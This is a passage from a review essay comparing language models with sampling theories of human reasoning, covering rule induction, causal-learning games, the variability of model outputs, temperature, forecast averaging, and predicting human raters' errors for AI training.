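The constant ε is the probability that an example is just a random number, so one stray example weakens a rule without eliminating it.

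Language models propose some rules much more often than others. The standard correction divides each rule's weight by the probability of proposing it, but Ellis could not get these probabilities from GPT-4. He therefore removed duplicates and counted each rule once, so the language model determines which rules enter the Bayesian step but not how much weight they get. In the number game, where he could try both methods, removing duplicates matched people slightly better.

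With 50 to 100 proposals, the model closely matched the average ratings of eight participants. It did poorly when the language model proposed rules without seeing the examples. With a weaker proposer, Llama 2, the match was worse with few proposals but almost as good with many. The number of proposals that best matches people therefore depends on the language model, so it is not an estimate of how many rules people consider.

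Ellis also modelled an experiment in which almost 1,600 people learned 112 concepts about coloured shapes. In each round, participants picked the shapes they thought belonged to a concept and then saw the correct answer. With 100 new proposals per round, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses and was nearly as accurate as they were. It also reproduced some of their mistakes. For example, when the concept was "the largest shape, provided that it is blue", both people and the model seemed to learn "the largest blue shape".

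### What a fitted prior can hide

Ellis tried two priors. The first rates a rule by how probable its wording is according to a small language model. The second describes the meaning of each rule C with 384 numbers, φ(C), and sets

P(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

where θ is a list of weights chosen to make the whole model predict human judgments. The first prior did reasonably well on the number game, but for the shapes it depended too much on how a rule was phrased, and the fitted prior was essential.

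The fitted prior generalizes beyond the data used to fit it. Ellis tested it on judgments he had left out of the fitting, and then on two new concepts with 16 new participants. It correctly predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority colour" within two rounds. For "shapes with the least common colour", it predicted four rounds, but people needed three.

Fitting a prior to people's answers can hide errors that come from small samples. Suppose two rules, A and B, fit the examples, and A deserves a probability of 90%. If each person thinks of only one rule, and half of them think of A, then the average probability they give to a number that fits only A will be 50%. A model that considers both rules would assign it 90%. But if a researcher fits the prior to people's answers, A's prior will fall until the model also assigns 50%, matching people for the wrong reason. Showing people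 both rules could distinguish the two explanations. Their average answer should rise to 90% if half of them had missed A, and stay at 50% if they found A less plausible.

The same example shows that the average of many small samples can differ greatly from the result of one large sample. The fit to averages is therefore weak evidence of how many rules each person considered. This casts doubt on Ellis's suggestion that each person might need only a couple of dozen proposals, given that 50 to 100 describe the average of eight people.

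### Discovering rules by experiment

People also choose what evidence to collect. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, modelled a game based on Zendo, in which players discover a hidden rule about scenes made of coloured blocks, such as "all are the same size". Players see one scene that follows the rule, build and test seven scenes of their own, and then judge eight new ones. The model keeps a small pool of rules and updates it after every test:

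1. A language model reads the first scene and proposes simple rules.
2. The program considers several possible scenes and tests the one whose result should tell it most about which rule is right.
3. After the result, it keeps the rules that explain the evidence well and asks the language model to revise the worst ones. For example, "there must be a blue block" might become "there must be a blue block touching a red block".
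4. It weighs each rule by its prior, which favours short rules, and by how well it explains all the results so far.
5. It draws a new pool according to these weights, so good rules multiply and bad ones disappear, and returns to step 2.

This is a form of local search, because a new rule is usually a small change to an old one. The alternative, which the researchers call batch inference, is to propose a new set of rules from all the evidence at once.

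They also compared hard rules, which have no exceptions, with fuzzy rules, which have some. On average, the fuzzy version assumes that a scene that satisfies the rule succeeds with probability 0.7, and that a scene that violates it fails with probability 0.9. Suppose rule A explains every result, and rule B explains all but one, in which it wrongly predicted success. That one error rules out B if the rules are hard. If they are fuzzy, the failure had a probability of 0.3 under B and 0.9 under A, so A is only three times as probable as B if the two started out equally probable.

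Piriyakulkij and colleagues measured human accuracy for each of ten rules, separately for scenes that followed the rule and scenes that broke it. A model with fuzzy rules and step-by-step updating explained 57% of the variance in these 20 accuracy scores, compared with 10% for hard rules and 5% for batch inference. So the order in which people received the evidence seems to matter, as it would for a local sampler.

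The match was much weaker for single judgments. Across 2,400 human answers, the best model's log-likelihood corresponded to a typical probability of 54% for the answer the person gave, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best earlier model reached 53%.

The language model was also better at proposing rules than at designing experiments. In the version with hard rules, the program scored 6.55 out of 8 when it selected scenes by their expected informativeness, 5.84 with random scenes, and 4.72 when the language model chose the scenes by itself.

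### Does a smaller budget make the model more human?

If people make mistakes because they consider few hypotheses, a model should resemble them most when its computing budget is limited. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this by varying the number of calls to the language model at each step, with 15 hypotheses per call. The model matched human accuracy poorly with a very small budget, better as the budget grew, and then worse again as it grew further. They interpret this inverted U as a sign that people reason with limited resources.

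The scores support this interpretation less. Each score is the total probability the model gave to the correct answers on the eight test scenes. People got 5.26 right on average.

| Hypotheses per step | Score with fuzzy rules | Score with hard rules |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.11 | 6.15 |
| 75 | 5.35 | 6.55 |
| 150 | 5.28 | 6.38 |

Most of the model's human-like inaccuracy came from fuzzy rules rather than limited sampling. Cutting the hard-rule model's budget from 75 hypotheses to 15 lowered its score by 0.4, whereas replacing its hard rules with fuzzy ones lowered it by 1.2. Even with 15 hypotheses, the hard-rule model was more accurate than people. If limited sampling were the main cause of human error, a larger budget should have made the fuzzy model more accurate than people too, but its score hardly changed between 75 and 150 hypotheses.

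The noise settings almost guarantee this. A learner who had found the correct rule but kept the average noise levels would give the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on the four scenes that follow the rule and 0.9 on the four that break it, which adds up to only 6.4 out of 8. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that using different noise levels for the two kinds of scene made the model more human-like. Partly for the same reason, they told the language model not to propose negative rules, such as "there is no green block". These choices may be realistic, since everyday regularities usually have exceptions, but they mean that the researchers built in some of the model's resemblance to people.

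The result does not rule out that people draw small samples. Even the smallest budget allowed more than 100 hypotheses over a whole game, whereas most estimates for people in earlier sections are between one and ten. The inverted U is also based on only 20 accuracy figures, so part of it could be chance.

### Rules that rarely come up

Small samples matter more when the language model rarely proposes the right rule. Psychologists study one such case with a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The machine may follow an "or" rule, where any one blicket is enough, or an "and" rule, where all the blickets must be on it together. Adults tend to assume an "or" rule even when the evidence favours an "and" rule, while four-year-olds follow the evidence more closely.

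In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the adult pattern in language models. The models played a text version of the task in which they chose what to put on the machine. With eight objects, they did worse under "and" rules, although a program that always chose the most informative test solved both kinds of rule perfectly. Giving the models that program's test results improved their answers, but most still made mistakes and GPT-4o still did worse under "and" rules, so poor exploration was only part of the problem.

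An invented example shows how such a bias combines with a small sample. Suppose two of four objects are blickets. There are six possible pairs, each with an "or" rule and an "and" rule, which makes 12 possible rules. A language model proposes "or" rules 90% of the time and "and" rules 10%, and it proposes each pair equally often.

| Independent proposals | Chance of missing the right rule if it is "or" | Chance of missing it if it is "and" |
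|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 93% |
| 16 | 7% | 76% |
| 96 | Almost 0% | 20% |

With enough proposals, all 12 rules will be on the list, and the bias will disappear if the researcher gives each the same weight. But if the researcher weights rules by how often the language model proposes them, "or" rules will start with 90% of the weight no matter how large the sample is.

GX-Chen and colleagues reduced this bias by having the language model write between 16 and 96 different hypotheses as short programs. They discarded repeats and gave the rest equal weight. The model then chose actions to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. As the number of different hypotheses grew, the models explored better and answered more accurately, and the gap between "and" and "or" rules closed. The larger number of hypotheses and the equal weights probably both contributed.

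It is less clear that adults have the same problem. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults run their own tests on a similar machine with four objects, and showed each person's tests and results to another adult. Under "and" rules, 69% of those who ran the tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Both people in each pair saw the same evidence, so a bias in the prior alone cannot explain the difference. People may have only a few rules in mind and choose tests that distinguish them, in which case someone else's tests may not distinguish the rules an observer is considering. Observers may also have paid less attention.

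Newer language models vary widely on this task. GPT-5 found both the right objects and the right rule in 22 of 24 games with "and" rules, a higher rate than the adults who ran their own tests (34 of 51). DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in only 8, although it solved all 24 games with "or" rules.

Even a large set of hypotheses can lack the right rule. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, had a language model infer how one list of numbers turns into another, for instance by removing duplicates and sorting the rest. The system learned new rules at about the same rate as people but, as in Banaji's study, similar scores don't necessarily mean similar reasoning. It used up to 257 calls to the language model per task to generate 64 hypotheses, condense them to eight, and write and repair programs for each. The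 64 hypotheses included a correct description in only 46% of trials, and the condensed set did in 35%. Yet the final programs gave the right answer in 62% of trials, because the system often repaired a program until it worked even though the description behind it was wrong.

### Doubting the evidence

Children's errors can also depend on how far they trust what they see. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed how 100 children aged 7 to 10 tried to open five boxes with 13 keys in five minutes. A teacher had told the children to match the colours of the keys and boxes, but this worked only for the red box. The number on the right key was actually the number of shapes on the box. Sixty-six children opened all five boxes, but only 15 children went on to apply the number rule to new boxes.

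The researchers modelled the children with a small set of hypotheses and tested two additions. The first let a child blame a failed attempt on a stiff lock instead of giving up the hypothesis. The second let the child invent new hypotheses along the way, including arbitrary pairings of keys and boxes. The table shows each version's error in predicting the number of boxes a child had opened over time. The last column uses a milder penalty for outcomes that never occurred in the simulations.

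| Version | Misfit | Misfit, milder penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of rules, full trust in the evidence | 327 | 101 |
| Doubts about the evidence | 109 | 85 |
| New hypotheses | 100 | 65 |
| Both additions | 46 | 45 |

The first version corresponds to Denison and colleagues' sampling hypothesis. It did worst under both penalties, although much of the gap in the first column came from the penalty itself. The study kept the set of hypotheses small, so it cannot show whether a larger set would have matched the children less well.

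Predicting which key a child would try next was much harder. The full model had an average misfit of 4.41 per attempt, not reliably different from the 4.47 for the version with new hypotheses but no doubts. Choosing at random among the 65 combinations of key and box would score about 4.7 by the same method, so the full model was only slightly better than chance.

Qin and colleagues also built a version in which a language model wrote the hypotheses as programs. GPT-5.2 could open all the boxes while keeping just one hypothesis at a time, whereas GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 needed about ten to do so consistently. Even with ten, DeepSeek never discovered the number rule. Success therefore depends on how good the language model's hypotheses are, as well as how many it keeps.

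The language models also behaved differently from the children. They always began by matching colours, but 21 children ignored the teacher's advice on their first attempt. After a few failures, GPT-5.2 examined the boxes systematically, while 30 children never picked one up to look at its other sides. The language models also didn't propose the arbitrary pairings that the model of the children needed. Qin and colleagues therefore warn against treating this version as a model of how children think.

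### A new model for each problem

A language model can also propose a whole model of a situation instead of a single rule. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested this idea with stories about sports tournaments. For example, Robin's team loses two canoe races and wins a third, and the question is how strong Robin is. The language model translates the results into conditions, adds relevant background knowledge (stronger athletes row faster, but effort varies from race to race), and writes a small probabilistic program. The program simulates many possible tournaments and discards those that contradict the story. The answer is Robin's strength in the remaining tournaments.

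The synthesised programs matched people's answers about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They generally did better than the same language model answering directly, especially when other participants had added unexpected details, such as a rower with a stomach virus. In some cases the language model alone gave too much weight to surprising results, letting a single loss cancel an athlete's good record.

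In this account, people differ because they build different models, not because each draws few samples. Wong and colleagues gave each simulated participant one program and drew 500 or 1,000 samples from it, so sampling error within a program was small. But their comparison cannot show that people draw that many samples, because each person gave five answers to every question and the researchers pooled the answers of all participants. The pooled answers would look much the same whether each person had drawn five samples or a thousand.

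Individual answers could help distinguish these explanations. Someone who builds one model and samples from it thoroughly should give consistent answers, even if they differ from everyone else's. For instance, if they think Robin lost through lack of effort, they should also expect Robin to do well in the next race. Someone who draws a few new samples for each question will contradict themselves more often. The study asked eight related questions about every story, so its data may already be enough to test this.

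## Do language model samples vary and err as people do?

Ten people who each answer a question once will usually disagree, and one person who answers it on ten different days will not always give the same answer either. Researchers who run a language model ten times on the same prompt sometimes treat the spread of its answers as a substitute for either kind of variation. To keep the two apart, write the answer of person i on occasion t as

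μ + aᵢ + eᵢₜ

where μ is the average answer, aᵢ is a lasting difference between this person and the average, and eᵢₜ is a fluctuation that changes from one occasion to the next. If the lasting differences have variance τ² and the fluctuations have variance σ², one person's repeated answers have a variance of σ², and a group in which everyone answers once has a variance of τ² + σ². Sampling theories describe what happens inside one mind, so they mainly concern σ². A model's runs should match σ² if they are to stand in for one person's samples, and τ² + σ² if they are to stand in for a population.

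How much a model's samples should vary depends a good deal on whether the target is one person or a group. Vul and Pashler's result on the crowd within implies that, for factual questions, the variance within one person's answers is about equal to the variance between people's average answers. A model that imitated one person perfectly would then show about half of the group's variance, or 71% of its standard deviation.

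### Lasting differences between people

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used an experiment in which people twice picked the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". A person's two picks tended to be closer together than the picks of two different people, so part of the disagreement between people was stable. Murthy and her co-authors then simulated populations with ten small open models, either by raising the temperature or by describing a different person in each prompt, but no model came close to human diversity.

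Newer models respond to descriptions of people, but too strongly. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. The profiles explained 19% of the variance in the real answers, but the variance they produced in the synthetic answers equaled 62% of the human total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models seemed to apply a rule to a few items in the profile, usually those closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential item, the next one became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions.

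Each synthetic respondent's answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) or 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the person it represented. Much of that failure was unavoidable, because even a perfect prediction from the profile would have correlated at about 0.44. Variation between repeated runs of the model was only 12% as large as the human variance that the profiles could not explain. That human variance includes both lasting differences between people and fluctuation in each person's answers, but even if only half of it were fluctuation, the model's variation would be about a quarter as large as the human fluctuation.

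### Earlier answers in the context

Separate runs of a language model are independent draws, so a series of 1,000 answers from separate runs will show almost no autocorrelation, whatever the model is like. Serial dependence can appear only if earlier answers stay in the context, the text the model reads before it answers.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits from 0 to 9. When the prompt listed all the earlier digits, successive digits had a slight negative correlation. When it gave only the last digit, the correlation was strong and changed sign with each additional step between the digits compared. A chain with a correlation of r = −0.6 between successive samples would show this pattern, with correlations of 0.36 after two steps and −0.22 after three. Local sampling usually has a positive r.

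Studies cited in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) found that people also alternate too often when they try to be random, so a negative correlation does not by itself make the model unlike them. But Gemini tended to jump away from the current digit, whereas Castillo and colleagues' participants favoured neighbouring heights.

Models produce more even samples when they can see their earlier answers. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed on every distribution when each number came from a separate call. When they generated the numbers in one batch, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions, but the median model passed on only 7%. *B-score* (2025) measures this difference by subtracting an answer's frequency within one conversation from its frequency in separate calls. If a model picks 7 in 70% of separate calls but only 10% of the time within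 a conversation, the score for 7 is 0.6. Neither format is a neutral way to sample a mind, because separate calls prevent answers from depending on each other and a shared context can lead the model to balance them.

The same tendency appears when models make judgments and haven't been asked to be random. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), three models accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in one context, 200 times in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. A judge with fixed opinions would also show a gap, of 1/29 or 3.4 points, because an accepted proposal cannot come up again in the same batch. But all three models still showed the effect in an analysis that accounted for the quality of each proposal.

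Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked inside 22 open-weight models to find out why one answer affects the next. For example, a model might answer "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong fixed the first answer as yes or no and measured how far this shifted the second. Each first answer left a trace in the network's internal activity, and much of this trace was the same across topics. Removing the shared part eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model. For some questions, the trace shifted the second answer in the opposite direction, and this was more common after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

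This mechanism differs from local sampling because the models' answers depended mostly on their general record of yes or no answers, not on the last hypothesis. The outward effects could still be similar. *AMEL* (2026) finds that accumulated earlier judgments shift a model's later ones in code review, content moderation and nutrition, and acknowledges that it lacks a human baseline. Without people judging the same items in the same order, researchers cannot tell whether the models' judgments shift more than people's do, or in a different direction.

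### How much separate runs vary

The spread of human answers is stable enough to compare language models with. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants answered 30 of the original questions. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages, and the distributions did not differ significantly, although a test with 30 people per question would miss small differences.

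*CogGym* compared this kind of spread with repeated runs at temperature 1. GPT-5.2 recovered 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. These figures compare runs of one model with answers from many people, so a model should aim for 100% only if it is meant to simulate a population. If fluctuation within a person accounts for half of the variance in these tasks too, GPT-5.2 varies at least as much as one person, and the other three vary less. Nobody has measured that share for most of the tasks. A model could also vary as much as people do without varying between the same answers.

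Some models' answers hardly vary. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 after sentences with "even" or "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor baker, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". The model's ratings differed in the same direction but were more extreme, averaging 1.41 and 5.00, and it gave the top rating in all 2,400 answers about "only".

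Open-ended tasks leave more room for variety. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, used recordings of 106 people who had named as many words beginning with F as they could in a minute. They gave 34 models, in 45 configurations, each person's age, education and number of correct words, and prompted the models to imitate that person. The table shows some of the configurations that produced about the right number of words.

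| | Different words in total | Words that only one participant gave |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 137 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 139 | 35 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |

Newer Claude models were less varied than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning before answering reduced variety in the Claude models but increased it slightly in GPT-5.2. Qiu and colleagues also assigned each simulated person to a randomly chosen model, but the mixture was still less varied than humans, probably because the models' vocabularies overlapped so much.

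### Why a higher temperature does not help

Temperature rescales a model's existing probabilities. Suppose a model gives a rating of 5 a probability of 99.99% and a rating of 4 a probability of 0.01%, while 40% of people would choose 4. At temperature T, the ratio of 4s to 5s becomes about 0.0001^(1/T). Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the share of 4s to only about 1%, and reaching 40% would require a temperature of about 23.

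By then the model would no longer be giving ratings. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 other tokens, each a trillionth as probable as 5 at T = 1. At T = 23, those tokens together would be about 18,000 times as probable as the two ratings combined, and the output would be gibberish. No temperature can make 4 more probable than 5, because changing the temperature doesn't change which tokens are more probable than others.

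Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. Brousse and Radpour's model gave highly stable ratings at every temperature from 0 to 2. Gu and colleagues used temperatures up to 10 when they asked for random numbers, but the samples still failed the statistical tests, and the models often didn't put a number where the prompt asked for one. Written reasoning adds a further difficulty, because the reasoning may determine the answer before the model reaches the token that states it.

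Training done after a model has learned to predict text seems to cause much of this narrowness. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%. Its base version, which lacks this later training, gave every digit between 5% and 14%. OLMo 3 showed the same contrast. Murthy and colleagues found that models trained to match human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that training. A base model is therefore a better candidate for recovering the variety in human text, although an even spread over digits does not show that its answers to other questions would vary as people's do. A heavily trained model can still vary considerably, as GPT-5.2's 72% in *CogGym* shows.

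### Asking for the distribution

Another remedy is to ask the model how people would answer. *CogGym* prompts the model to estimate how a group's answers would be distributed, instead of answering as one participant. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in text experiments, this reduced the median distance from the human distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.29 with ten ordinary runs to 0.11. The distance between two halves of the human participants averages 0.05. The ordinary runs were about as far from the human distribution as a uniform distribution, which ignores the question and averages 0.28, though part of their distance is due to the small sample.

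A computer can then draw answers from the stated distribution. The model should not draw them itself, because it can state the correct probabilities without following them. Gu and colleagues prompted Gemini models to inspect one of four servers at random, with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Strong models can also work out for themselves that equal probabilities are best. Yet an attacker who always chose the least protected server would have succeeded at least 96% of the time, rather than the 75% expected under equal probabilities. The models did much better when given outside random numbers to convert into the required distribution.

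A language model is more useful when it states a distribution of answers, but this approach abandons the idea that it samples as a mind does. The model instead forecasts other people's answers, usually for each question separately, so the forecast does not show which answers go together. If half of a group says yes to each of two questions, the same people may have said yes both times, or each half may have said yes to a different question. A model of individual reasoning must include this information, as well as how much each person would vary on a second attempt.

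### Averaging the answers of several models

Averaging over different models could supply some of the variety that one model lacks. Suppose K forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With ρ = 0.8, averaging 15 forecasters removes only 19% of the variance, and no number of them could remove more than 20%.

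In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on prediction-market questions. On 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, the plain average of the forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A weighted combination fitted to older questions reached 0.241. The weights tended to be higher for models whose errors were unlike those of the others (a rank correlation of 0.48) and were almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

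Douven concludes that a crowd of models can be wise if it combines different kinds of error. That is plausible, but some of the gain may come simply from making cautious forecasts. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, almost as well as the full combination, and it can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. The human traders were much more accurate than the models. On the larger set of 208 questions, the models' average forecast had about twice the squared error of the market price from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. So a crowd of models can't yet replace a crowd of people, even when the aim is to forecast accurately rather than to resemble people.

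### Whether the errors match

A model can be right as often as people and still make different errors. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the other three did so 50% of the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons hidden in some rounds, and then chose the one they thought was the 90% button. People found the right button in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy, and GPT-5 mini did about as well as people.

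The researchers split each player's losses into two parts. To measure the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion, they kept the evidence the player had gathered but replaced the final choice with the best one. The remaining loss came from pressing uninformative buttons. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model gathered worse evidence than people did.

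Causal judgments allow a closer test, because local sampling predicts particular errors. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each have a 50% chance of occurring, independently of each other. Either one always wets the lawn, and nothing else does. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. If the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 50%. Psychologists call this drop explaining away, and people usually make it too small. They also tend to treat independent causes as related. Davis and Rehder's mutation sampler would produce both errors, because its starting states make it too often visit cases in which both causes are present or both are absent.

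Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave 11 such problems to more than 20 models and compared their answers with those of 48 students. Most models explained away much more strongly than people, whose average drop was about 10 points, and most treated the causes as independent. Yet the best models' answers had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with people's. A model's answers can therefore correlate highly with people's without showing the errors that sampling theory tries to explain. Dettki and colleagues suggest, much as Sobel and colleagues did, that people allow for unmentioned causes, while the models follow the stated rules more strictly.

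Even when models make the same error as people, its size and spread can differ. The models in Banaji's study, which condemned Bayesian reasoners more harshly than people did, also gave much more uniform estimates. In at least 99% of sessions, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated such shares first, it then gave the more likely answer a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions. When it estimated them last, the median probability was 95%. Question order also affected people, but less. Like Jev's all-or-nothing errors, this uniformity looks more like a learned response than like sampling.

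Most of the mismatch between models and people is not due to models being more accurate. In the 11 *CogGym* experiments with reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Gemini's answers were more like people's in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Across all the text experiments, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variance in people's average answers, compared with 93% for another group of people. Training on human behaviour does not always reduce the mismatch. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychological experiments, explained 42% of the variance, less than the 48% explained by the ordinary version.

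### Predicting where human raters go wrong

A model that reproduced human errors would be useful to AI developers, who train their systems on people's ratings of the systems' outputs. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) addresses how to keep raters' systematic errors out of this process. It assumes that someone could in principle establish the quality of each output, and that the AI system knows more about the task than the raters do. It proposes studying remedies such as pooling ratings from several people, weighting ratings by confidence and giving raters more time.

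The value of these remedies depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose R raters each judge an output m times. If all of them share an error β on that output, the expected squared error of their average is

β² + τ²/R + σ²/(Rm)

If β², τ² and σ² are all 1, a single rating has an expected squared error of 3. Averaging ten ratings from one person reduces it to 2.1, and averaging one rating from each of ten people reduces it to 1.2. Neither method reduces the shared error, so that error is the most worthwhile part to predict.

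A sampler would therefore have to match people output by output. Suppose raters misjudge 20 outputs in 100, and a model also misjudges 20. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, they will overlap on about four outputs, and raters will be no more likely to misjudge the outputs the model gets wrong than any others. The sampler would also have to get the direction of each error right, since a developer needs to know whether raters will overrate or underrate an output. Asking a model to state the distribution of ratings is a better starting point than running it repeatedly, because most models' answers vary too little between runs.

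Judging AISI's other proposals would require the sampler to reproduce how people reach their ratings. More time helps only raters who stopped sampling too early, and confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy when a rater's mistaken beliefs produce ten samples that all agree. Raters also see outputs in sequence, so the sampler's ratings would have to depend on earlier ones as people's do, instead of showing the reversals that Li and Ding found in models.

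Researchers need to test any such sampler on outputs whose quality they know but raters cannot easily see. Computer code is a natural place to start. AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will work, which researchers can check by running it. They could fit the sampler to people's ratings of some programs, use it to predict which of the others people will misjudge, and compare its predictions with those of a simple rule, such as that people overrate long, tidy code.
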